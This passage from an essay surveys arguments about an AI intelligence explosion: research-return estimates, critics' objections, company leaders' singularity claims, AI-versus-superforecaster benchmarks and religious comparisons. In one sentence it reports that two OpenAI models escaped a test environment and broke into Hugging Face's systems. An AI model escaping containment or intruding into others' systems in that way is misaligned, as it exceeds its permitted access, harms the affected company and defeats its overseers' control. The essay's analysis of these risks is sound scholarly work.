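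Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing. They measured improvement by how much computing power a system needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a doubling time of about 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. An informal analysis of what it costs to run language models of equal quality gave 3.6 months, though that figure also reflected cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months.

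They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and concluded that software had probably been improving faster than effort had been growing, which puts r above 1. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and research effort doubles every year, r is 2. For r to be only 1, effort would also have to double every six months.

Other evidence in the report supports a general rule less strongly. A survey of all kinds of algorithms found that, on large problems, close to half of the families had gained almost no efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models because they thought these were the most likely basis for automated researchers. That choice is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend on a field with a short history, in a period when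 it was attracting exceptional amounts of money.

In its 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI made its own estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges included values below 1, so the estimates don't give a firm answer. The essay also describes serious problems with the measures of both research effort and results, and the equation is most sensitive to such errors when the estimated range spans 1.

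A further problem with counting researchers is that AI companies also gave them far more computing power for experiments in the years when they were hiring more of them. If much of the progress came from the experiments, crediting it all to the researchers would be a mistake, and adding automated researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

How much additional researchers speed up research depends on how well they can substitute for computing power. Economists measure substitution by an elasticity, which is high when more of one input can easily make up for less of the other. Suppose that researchers and computing power contribute equally to research output, and that the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, a standard formula gives about thirty times as much research. With an elasticity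 of 0.5, it gives less than twice as much, and even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity with two models and got opposite results. Researchers substituted well for computing power in the baseline model, but poorly in one that accounted for the need to run experiments at the scale of the most advanced systems.

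Eth and Davidson recognised this difficulty, and also that training a new system can take months however clever its designers are. They answered that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so both could speed up as software improved. Researchers sometimes learn a great deal from small experiments. But if they must test an idea at full scale before they can trust it, the saving in computing power is smaller, because full-scale systems keep growing.

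### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad thinks the growth that the singularity hypothesis requires is very unlikely. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" he argues that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs very good evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as a field develops. His main example comes from economists who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

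This shows that difficulty grows, but not that it grows fast enough to stop a runaway. Chip density doubled about every two years in that period, or some twenty-one times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Eth and Davidson's measure, r, was therefore about 5 for chip density, well above the threshold. There was no runaway because people designed the chips, and better chips did not produce a matching number of new designers. The dispute is over whether better AI systems would produce a matching increase in the number of AI researchers.

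Thorstad's better argument is what he calls the sublinearity of intelligence growth. In fields such as computer chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence grows the same way, software efficiency could double many times while the systems running on it became only modestly more capable. Every estimate of r described so far concerns efficiency, because it is easier to measure than capability. Eth and Davidson themselves say that new capabilities may have mattered more than efficiency, and that nobody has a good way to measure them.

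The problem with this argument is that performance has no natural unit. A chess program that gains a fixed number of rating points each year improves linearly on the rating scale, but each gain of 400 points multiplies its expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same progress could be described as exponential. A takeoff depends on how much faster a more capable system does AI research, which neither its chess rating nor its computing bill measures. Still, many critics share Thorstad's general expectation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among those who argue that diminishing returns or more basic limits would prevent a rapid escape from human control.

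Even if the critics are right about diminishing returns, change could be very fast for a while. If r is 0.9, there is no blow-up, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 8 per cent longer than the last. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months, and full automation suddenly makes research ten times faster. The next doubling then takes about eighteen days. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about nine months, and progress slows to its old pace only after about thirty doublings.

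Some limit outside the equation would probably take effect long before the thirtieth doubling, and the tenfold jump would be impossible if computing power were a severe bottleneck. But the example shows that a takeoff lasting months does not require finite-time blow-up, although arguments about the singularity often combine the two. Blow-up needs returns above 1, while a takeoff lasting months needs only a large enough jump in research speed and returns that are not too far below 1.

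### Friction

The novelist Gregory Benford made the shortest objection in Hanson's 1998 collection, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. By resistance he meant that nothing works perfectly. Machines have glitches and power failures. Anyone who raced ahead would still depend on physical necessities and have to defend them against people who resented being left behind.

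Whether a resistive term removes the infinity depends on how fast the term grows with ability. In the earlier example with e = 0.5, ability blows up at time 2. If we add a drag that is proportional to ability and cancels half of the growth at the start, the blow-up still happens, at about time 2.8, because the self-improvement term grows faster than the drag. A drag that grows with the square of ability prevents the blow-up. Even if it cancels only 1 per cent of the growth at the start, ability levels off at 10,000 times its starting value.

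Benford is therefore right that some resistance could always keep the curve finite. But in this last case ability still rises suddenly, from 100 at about time 1.85 to 5,000 at about time 2.08. That is a fiftyfold increase in less than an eighth of the time since the start. To prevent a sudden change, resistance has to become strong early, and Benford gave no reason to expect that it would.

Max More questioned whether human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much better. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. He saw no reason why an AI should do better, since a community of people can also divide up a task and so think faster than one person. He argued that speed would not help much without better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades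 or even centuries.

More's comparison overlooks an advantage that software has over brains. Researchers can copy a program, change one part of it and see the same day whether it works better, at least if the program is small. More was also thinking mainly of a few fast minds, and said that millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though still no radical discontinuity. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after automated researchers exist, AI companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. If so, More's own reasoning allows for rapid progress in the laboratory.

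A stronger argument, from More, is that a superintelligence would still have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for the computers to raise productivity. A firm cannot get a factory built or a drug through its trials just by thinking faster. For everyday life to change quickly, machines would have to get around such delays as well as improve themselves.

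Hal Finney, replying on the mailing list, warned that new ideas might leave the laboratories much faster than society could absorb them, so that some people pushed forward while others held back. He called this "social shear", borrowing from engineering, where shear strain often ends in a sudden break. On this view, slow institutions may let the gap widen rather than make the change gentle. Hanson answered that there have always been far more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that economic growth has long worked this way. History supports Hanson, but it includes no case in which the ideas came from minds that could act on them without waiting for people.

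Hanson also offered evidence that gains run out. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get quicker with practice, but their improvement slows. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century without rising any faster at the end. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder," he wrote. He also argued that a single improvement in speed makes some kinds of production cheaper and so raises output once, but does not by itself make output grow faster afterwards.

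The example of the engineers is the closest to self-improvement. Finney answered it by suggesting that computers might still have been doing too little of the thinking to affect the overall rate, and that they would matter much more once their total power exceeded that of human brains. This is plausible, because if people do nine-tenths of the work, making the other tenth instantaneous raises the pace by only about 11 per cent. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate, growth at their existing pace would mean a doubling every two years or so, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. His reply assumes that computers would keep improving at the old rate after they took over improving themselves, which is the point in dispute. But he was right that Vinge had given no testable relation between thinking speed and growth.

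### Who experiences a break

How sudden the singularity seems also depends on whether one is looking forward or back. In June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that living through it would probably feel manageable. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, using the term for the edge of a black hole, but he added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He observed that people are amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit" and described technological progress as a long exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

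This correctly describes an exponential curve. If ability doubles every year, then in any year it is about a thousand times what it was ten years earlier and about a thousandth of what it will be ten years later. From every point on the curve, the growth ahead looks like a cliff, which would explain why people can live through enormous change without noticing a break.

But the description is correct only if e is zero, and Altman also gives reasons to think it might not be. He wrote that existing tools were helping people build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he noted that no system was rewriting its own code without human help. He added that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different, and he said the same of robots that build more robots. A change like that would take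 progress off the single smooth curve he described, and the singularity could then be abrupt.

A year later Altman made the singularity sound less gradual. In July 2026 he said on the podcast *Relentless* that it had arrived, and added "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". He spoke after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's view with Kurzweil's, in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity in an unmistakable break. On Altman's view, almost any new capability could count as a sign that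 the singularity has begun, which makes his claim hard to test.

Other heads of AI companies have been more cautious or have meant something else by "singularity". Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May 2026 of standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He meant that current AI agents were a dress rehearsal for the event.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reject Altman's claim. They point out that a language model's internal settings are fixed once its training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A better model requires another training run, which people have to start. The fixed settings matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest, because Good's process requires machines to design their successors, which a model could do without altering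 itself while running. Their point that people still start and direct the work is more relevant, because it bears on how much of the research loop AI has taken over. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity, and says that if there is one, it will not come this decade.

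People on the ground hear a sonic boom, but the pilot does not. In this argument the roles are reversed. The head of the company, in the pilot's position, announces that the moment has come, while several observers on the ground say they have heard nothing. He may know something they do not. But he also has a company to promote, and people who work on a technology every day are not always the best judges of how much it has changed the world outside.

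Suddenness depends on the observer, but it is still real. A sonic boom can break a window whether or not the pilot notices it. We can define a change as sudden for a person or institution if it happens faster than they can respond. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency over nine months might seem orderly to the engineers who worked on each doubling, but it would be sudden for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

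Observers could time successive doublings to see whether they were getting shorter, as they would on a runaway curve but not on Altman's exponential. If the feedback were strong, with e at 0.5, the doubling time would halve after two doublings. If e were 0.05, it would fall by only about 30 per cent over a thousandfold improvement.

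## The case that foresight grows with the technology

As technology advances, forecasters get better instruments, more data and faster computers, and they now have AI systems that make forecasts of their own. Vinge's prediction wall, the date beyond which a given observer can say nothing useful, applies to people who stay as they are while machines become far more intelligent. For forecasters whose tools keep improving, the wall would move back as they approached it. If it moved fast enough, somebody in 2040 would see as far ahead as Vinge's commentators did in 1998, and nobody would ever reach the wall.

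### An observer who keeps up

Chislenko proposed in 1998 to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He liked the term because a horizon belongs to an observer, can be approached at many different points, and keeps moving away. Every prediction, he wrote, has an observer who estimates particular quantities some time ahead, so people with different models of the world can have different horizons on the same day. He expected growth in many fields to exceed what people could analyse without artificial aids. But he thought large research groups might build increasingly accurate models of all of civilisation, and that civilisation would then use them to predict its own behaviour better than any earlier civilisation had.

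Sullivan agreed that progress bewilders observers who don't update their understanding. His examples were isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society and, more extreme, a chimpanzee whose species early humans are driving to extinction. But the people who cause the changes constantly revise their models, and Sullivan found it "unsupported and implausible" that even they would lose track of events. He thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, though perhaps only with far better education.

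He also described how tools had already extended foresight. Without tools, a person has to invent, judge and remember possible courses of events. Paper can store much of what they would otherwise have to remember, and computers can evaluate courses of events too complicated for anyone to work through unaided. Chip engineers use existing chips to simulate a new one before they build it, so in their case the same machines speed up the change and improve the forecast.

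Michael Lorrey, another participant in the email discussion, took the argument to its limit and concluded that the singularity will always be in the future. He reasoned that people become more intelligent as they approach it, so they should be able to imagine more distant futures too. In a chart he drew, people see farther up the curve of progress as it gets steeper, by just enough to make up for the steepness. The whole argument depends on this match, but he gave no reason to expect it.

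Sullivan's claim is easier to defend, but like Moravec's, it is only about following events as they happen, not foreseeing them. Chislenko's exception for research groups also leaves out most people, so only a few institutions would be able to see further ahead.

### Limits that bind any mind

A forecaster can know some things about a superintelligence without being as intelligent, because some limits apply to every mind. Nielsen's example is the speed of light. By special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think that nobody can.

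His more interesting example is a limit that people discovered late. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns the state A into two copies, AA, and the state B into BB. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the machine receives the combination A + B, it has to produce AA + BB. Two true copies of the combination would be (A + B)(A + B), which also contains AB and BA. Any machine that copies both A and B therefore fails to copy their combination.

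Nielsen pointed out that this proof needed only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so someone might have found it half a century earlier. People may already have the theory they need to work out many other limits on future technology. Better mathematical tools would help them do so, and in this respect foresight does grow with technology.

Computer science has similar limits. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, which the proof doesn't cover, though most theorists would expect it to be true. Many larger questions about what computers can do efficiently were still open when he wrote, and he expected the answers to reveal more about what even a dominant AI could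 and couldn't do.

Such limits occasionally matter in practice. Somebody who sends an encryption key as a series of single quantum states can be confident that a superintelligent eavesdropper will not copy them unnoticed, though it might still get the key by bribing the recipient. Limits of this kind rule out particular methods but rarely determine who gets what they want. Relativity, for example, is compatible with both human flourishing and human extinction. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

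Bostrom argued that people will build the first superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. Its technology will give it great power to make the world fit those values. Predicting the long-run outcome therefore requires finding out what its builders will want.

Bostrom turned this into a forecasting method. A forecaster lists the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, then works out which state of the world contains the most of each value. The world probably settles into one of those states. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once events get onto one of the tracks, they follow it to its end.

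The method is attractive because it replaces a question about an incomprehensible mind with a question about people. It also gets easier with time, because in the last years before a superintelligence, a forecaster would know who was building it and could ask them what they were trying to do.

But this argument assumes that builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom knew that they might fail, and he imagined a machine that fills the universe with park benches. He treated this as the result of a serious mistake and reasoned about what follows if nobody makes one. If builders cannot reliably give a machine the values they intend, a list of the few things people might want is of little use to a forecaster. There are far more ways to get those values wrong, and nobody has chosen among them.

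Bostrom himself also acknowledged that even a forecaster who knew the machine would maximise pleasure might be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter contains the most of it. If several superintelligences compete, the result may be one that none of their builders wanted, though Bostrom hoped to use economics to predict some of the machines' behaviour in that case.

### What chaos does to a forecast

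The chief objection to the idea that foresight grows with the technology is that greater intelligence may add very little foresight, for machines as well as for people. Guinn (2020) makes this case in the AI conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, arguing that the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future and plan for it. If prediction improves only slightly when knowledge grows enormously, superintelligent machines may be hardly more capable than people.

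His main evidence comes from chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to small differences at the start. In a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially. If the error at the start is ε, after a time t it is roughly

ε·e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for that time gives the forecast horizon:

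T = (1/λ)·ln(tolerance/error)

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of measurement. A measurement ten times as accurate adds a fixed amount to the horizon, and one a hundred times as accurate adds only twice that amount.

Guinn demonstrates this with a simple rule that squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats the process on the result. The numbers jump about and never repeat. Suppose they give an object's position in metres, once a second, and we measure its starting position to within a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. The prediction is out by more than half after 49 steps. With a measurement a million times better, it lasts for 74 steps. Those 25 extra steps imply a λ of about 0.55, so the error grows by about 74 per cent at every step. Even if we could measure to the Planck length, which Guinn thinks is the finest scale possible in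 our universe, the horizon would be only 3.14 times the original one.

Guinn found the same pattern in an example of the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity. Measurements about 10²⁵ times as precise made the forecast last 5.6 times as long. He also cites weather researchers who concluded that local forecasts will never be accurate beyond 15 or 16 days, whatever data anyone collects. Weather services have extended the useful range of their forecasts by about a day per decade, while their computers became many times faster each decade.

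Forecasters can predict the general range of outcomes much further ahead than the details. In Guinn's example, the number always stays between −2 and 2, however poor the measurement was. He mentions this to show that better measurement adds nothing past the horizon, but it also shows that some knowledge remains there despite the chaos. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day in 2040, but everyone knows that July will be warmer than January.

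Such a range is reliable only while the rule stays the same. If one subtracts 2.1 instead of 1.9 in Guinn's example, starting from 0.5 as he did, the number leaves the old range at the fourteenth step and passes 200,000 at the twentieth. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to throw away the old rules, so ranges that held before it may not hold afterwards.

Chaos also limits some forecasts much more than others. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the orbits take millions of years to become large. Nobody has measured λ for a whole society, and it probably differs from one question to the next. A close election may depend on the weather that morning, while the number of forty-year-olds in twenty years depends mostly on how many twenty-year-olds there are now.

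Guinn goes too far when he infers that superintelligent machines would be hardly more capable than people. A driver cannot predict gusts of wind a minute ahead, but he stays on the road by correcting the steering as each one arrives. A machine that reacted faster could control more without foreseeing any further. The driver's corrections also make the car's position much easier for an outside observer to predict. For the same reason, a weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win.

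Guinn's other evidence comes from chess, where the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. He had Stockfish, a leading chess program, choose moves in 100 unfinished games while he varied how many positions it could examine. He judged its choices against the three best moves it found after examining about 17 billion positions, which took four hours. Its choices improved quickly at first as it searched further, but it was just as likely to choose the best move after 8 million positions as after a billion. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the number changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time.

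Since Stockfish also set the standard, the experiment could not detect moves better than Stockfish's own. Guinn notes that AlphaZero, a neural-network program, had already beaten Stockfish heavily. He also calculates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of its games, so even a small advantage in foresight can decide who wins.

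### Foresight against speed

Whether the wall recedes depends on whether forecasters can outpace the changes they are trying to forecast. An invented example shows how to work this out with the formula. Suppose a forecaster's error starts at a thousandth of what she can tolerate and doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, so her forecasts are useful for about ten years.

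Suppose AI now makes her a thousand times more capable, and her accuracy improves in proportion. Her error starts at a millionth of the tolerance and needs twenty doublings to reach it, so she can see twenty years ahead instead of ten. But if the same technology also makes everything happen a thousand times faster, the error doubles about every nine hours, and twenty doublings take about a week. In calendar time, her foresight is then 500 times shorter than the original ten years.

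| Speed of change, compared with before | How far ahead she can see |
|---|---|
| the same | 20 years |
| 2 times | 10 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | about 7 days |

On these assumptions, she keeps up only if the speed of change no more than doubles. Greater accuracy cannot make up for the highest speed, at which errors double a thousand times a year. To see ten years ahead, she would need a starting error with about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point.

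The result depends most on the assumption that errors multiply, and other assumptions reverse it. If a clock gains a second a day, its error grows in proportion to time, so making it a thousand times more accurate keeps it within a given tolerance for a thousand times as long. With the same improvement, a forecast whose errors grew this way would reach as far ahead by the calendar as before, even if events sped up a thousandfold. Errors that build up as random steps grow more slowly, with the square root of time, because the steps partly cancel one another. If better knowledge made each step a thousand times smaller, the forecast would last a million times as long at the old pace of events, and a thousand times as long by the calendar after the same speed-up.

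Change might also accelerate far less than forecasting tools improve. This would happen if factories and organisations were as slow to change as More describes, or if governments or companies decided to hold progress back. The receding wall argument is therefore much stronger for a soft takeoff than for a hard one.

The distance to the horizon also depends on whose time we count. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would experience that week as about twenty years, while a parliament would still have only seven days' notice. For the machine, the horizon has moved further away, as Sullivan said it would for people who did not stand still.

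### How well machines forecast now

Until recently, nobody could test whether AI would improve foresight on ordinary questions, because AI systems were plainly worse forecasters than skilled people. That has changed in about the past year.

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Nobody can know the answers when the questions are set, so, as Epoch AI notes, the systems cannot have learned them in training. In many older comparisons, researchers asked models about past events, and the results are unreliable because the models partly remembered the answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests, because information about the outcome often leaks into them.

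Software generates some of the questions from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar websites. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

Forecasters have traditionally measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Since March 2026 ForecastBench has converted this to a scale on which always saying 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. At that time the superforecasters still led on both sorts of question, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells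 superforecasters' work.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the opposite in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference like the one observed 41 per cent of the time, so the results don't show that either is better. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored too close to the superforecasters for the institute to tell them apart.

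The human side of this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It says the estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

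Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different problem with the market questions. Forecasters can do well by copying the current market price, which they receive with each question. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough settled market questions to judge had done worse than the market price. After allowing for luck across so many tests, Dominus found none that had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so parity on these questions may mean only that both stay near the market price.

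Better evidence comes from contests in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs one between a team of AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters chosen for their record. In February, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake these professionals by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores since the contest began, with zero meaning that the two sides did equally well.

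| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots fell further behind for two seasons while language models were improving, so no single change between seasons means much. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of about −29 to −11 for the second quarter of 2025. But that whole range is well below zero, while the last two results are close to zero. The best bots have very probably caught up, or nearly caught up, with a strong team of people.

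Those results depend on choosing the best bots. The summer team contained only the top ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. On a list that ranked people and bots individually, Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

The most publicised result came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to anybody, which an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat entries from four companies that had raised more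 than $15 million between them.

The cup's result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and the scoring rewards being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can revise its forecast at any hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

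His explanation of how they caught up supports the idea that the wall is receding. He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, his company's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Top human forecasters already use AI in the same way. AI has also made forecasts far cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

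It is unclear how much more accurate AI forecasters can become. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off at about their accuracy. If they are not, AI will far surpass them. One argument for a nearby limit comes from a 2010 study in which prediction markets had errors only 3 per cent smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports results and 6 per cent smaller for cinema takings.

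The essay replies that sport is a poor test because leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. It adds that the markets' small gain was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Its author thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond people. Parity could therefore be a stage that AI passes through or the point where it stops, and results from a single year can't show which.

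### Ordinary questions and a takeoff

All these tests cover the near future. The cup's questions run for about four months, and Good Judgment pointed out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Skill can extend a forecaster's range. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But a fivefold gain in range would not make up for a tenfold gain in the speed of events, and nobody has shown that AI can forecast well years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at one of the AI companies, thinks that people still have an advantage at that range, though capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this.

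A takeoff raises harder questions than whether some event will happen by September. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists several that remain open. Anyone who wants to influence a takeoff needs conditional forecasts, such as how the risk of losing control would change if governments limited the size of training runs. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its specialists expected gradual improvement but still rated AI systems below superforecasters.

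Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, governments might limit training runs only after a frightening accident, so limits would be correlated with high risk without causing it. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure its effect, but they cannot replay the arrival of superintelligence.

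The best forecasters also do unusually badly at predicting AI progress. They have underestimated it, and so have AI systems used for forecasting. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because successful forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust slightly for the case at hand. For AI, reasoning from a general theory about the effects of more computing power might work better. Some specialists instead regard the errors as one correlated mistake about a few unusual years and expect the usual method to work again.

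The difficulty would be worse in a takeoff, because the machines are best at researching past cases thoroughly. An AI can find every Ethiopian election on record, but no superintelligence has ever appeared for it to study. The forecaster who works with one of the AI companies thinks judgement matters less than he once believed, because machines can base almost every part of a forecast on history and analysis. In a takeoff, they would have to rely much more on analysis.

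Asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not solve this. The institute's specialists told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster then gives higher probabilities for everything related to AI, without really working out what would follow.

Once a takeoff had begun, forecasts a few weeks ahead might still be valuable, and forecasters would have fresh evidence. The companies whose machines were taking off would be best placed to make these forecasts, since they would have the strongest forecasting systems and see each result first. Chislenko's well-informed research groups would then exist, but outsiders would learn their forecasts only if the companies chose to share them.

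## The case that belief in the singularity is a religion

Some of the first people to compare the singularity to a religion were sympathetic to the idea. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, More wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Broderick had just published a book about the singularity, which he called the Spike, but he admitted that people had heard such prophecies before, in religious revelations of the end time. He regretted that Vinge's dates fell so close to those of the superstitious. Sullivan had seen nothing to suggest that belief in minds beyond all human comprehension was "anything more than religious faith".

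### The labels and who used them

Brin called the tradition behind Vinge's idea "techno-transcendentalism". He wrote that people had always tried to reach a higher state through prayer, moral conduct or mental discipline, and that in the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill. He counted among these Marxists, Freudians, and enthusiasts for eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies and encryption. He said such people often despised their society, which he thought was often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

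People can put a religious sort of hope in a technology that works. The technologies on Brin's list had mixed results. Enthusiasts in the 1950s promised that nuclear power would become too cheap to meter. It never did, but it supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

The best-known religious label for the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", which SF Encyclopedia traces to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with two other novelists, a reader identifies the speaker as Ellen Ngwethu, who is mocking the Outwarders, people who have made themselves more than human. In the plot the nerds turn out to be right, since they get their Rapture and are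 still conscious afterwards.

Readers soon began to use the phrase as a synonym for "Singularity". Shalizi put it in brackets after that word in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of the novel. In an interview quoted by Canavan (2008), Charles Stross credited MacLeod with "the rapture of the nerds" and complained about writers who had misunderstood Vinge's idea and made it "a substitute for magic pixie dust". Stross and Cory Doctorow titled their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

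In 2000 Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published *One Half a Manifesto* on the website Edge. In it he attacked a wider set of beliefs about computers, which he sometimes called "cybernetic totalism". He thought this dogma could transform human experience more than any earlier ideology, religion or political system had. At the end he compared it to Marxism, whose greatest crime, in his view, was to claim to be the only complete way of understanding life. Lanier and Brin were both thinking of political ideologies at least as much as of churches.

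In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argues outright that belief in superintelligence is a form of religion, under the heading "Religion 2.0". He endorses the phrase "nerd Apocalypse" but attributes it to other people. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, which drew attention to the talk again in June 2026, presents the phrase as his own. Cegłowski mostly attacks people who fear that a superintelligence will destroy humanity, whereas MacLeod's character Ellen Ngwethu mocks people who wanted the singularity.

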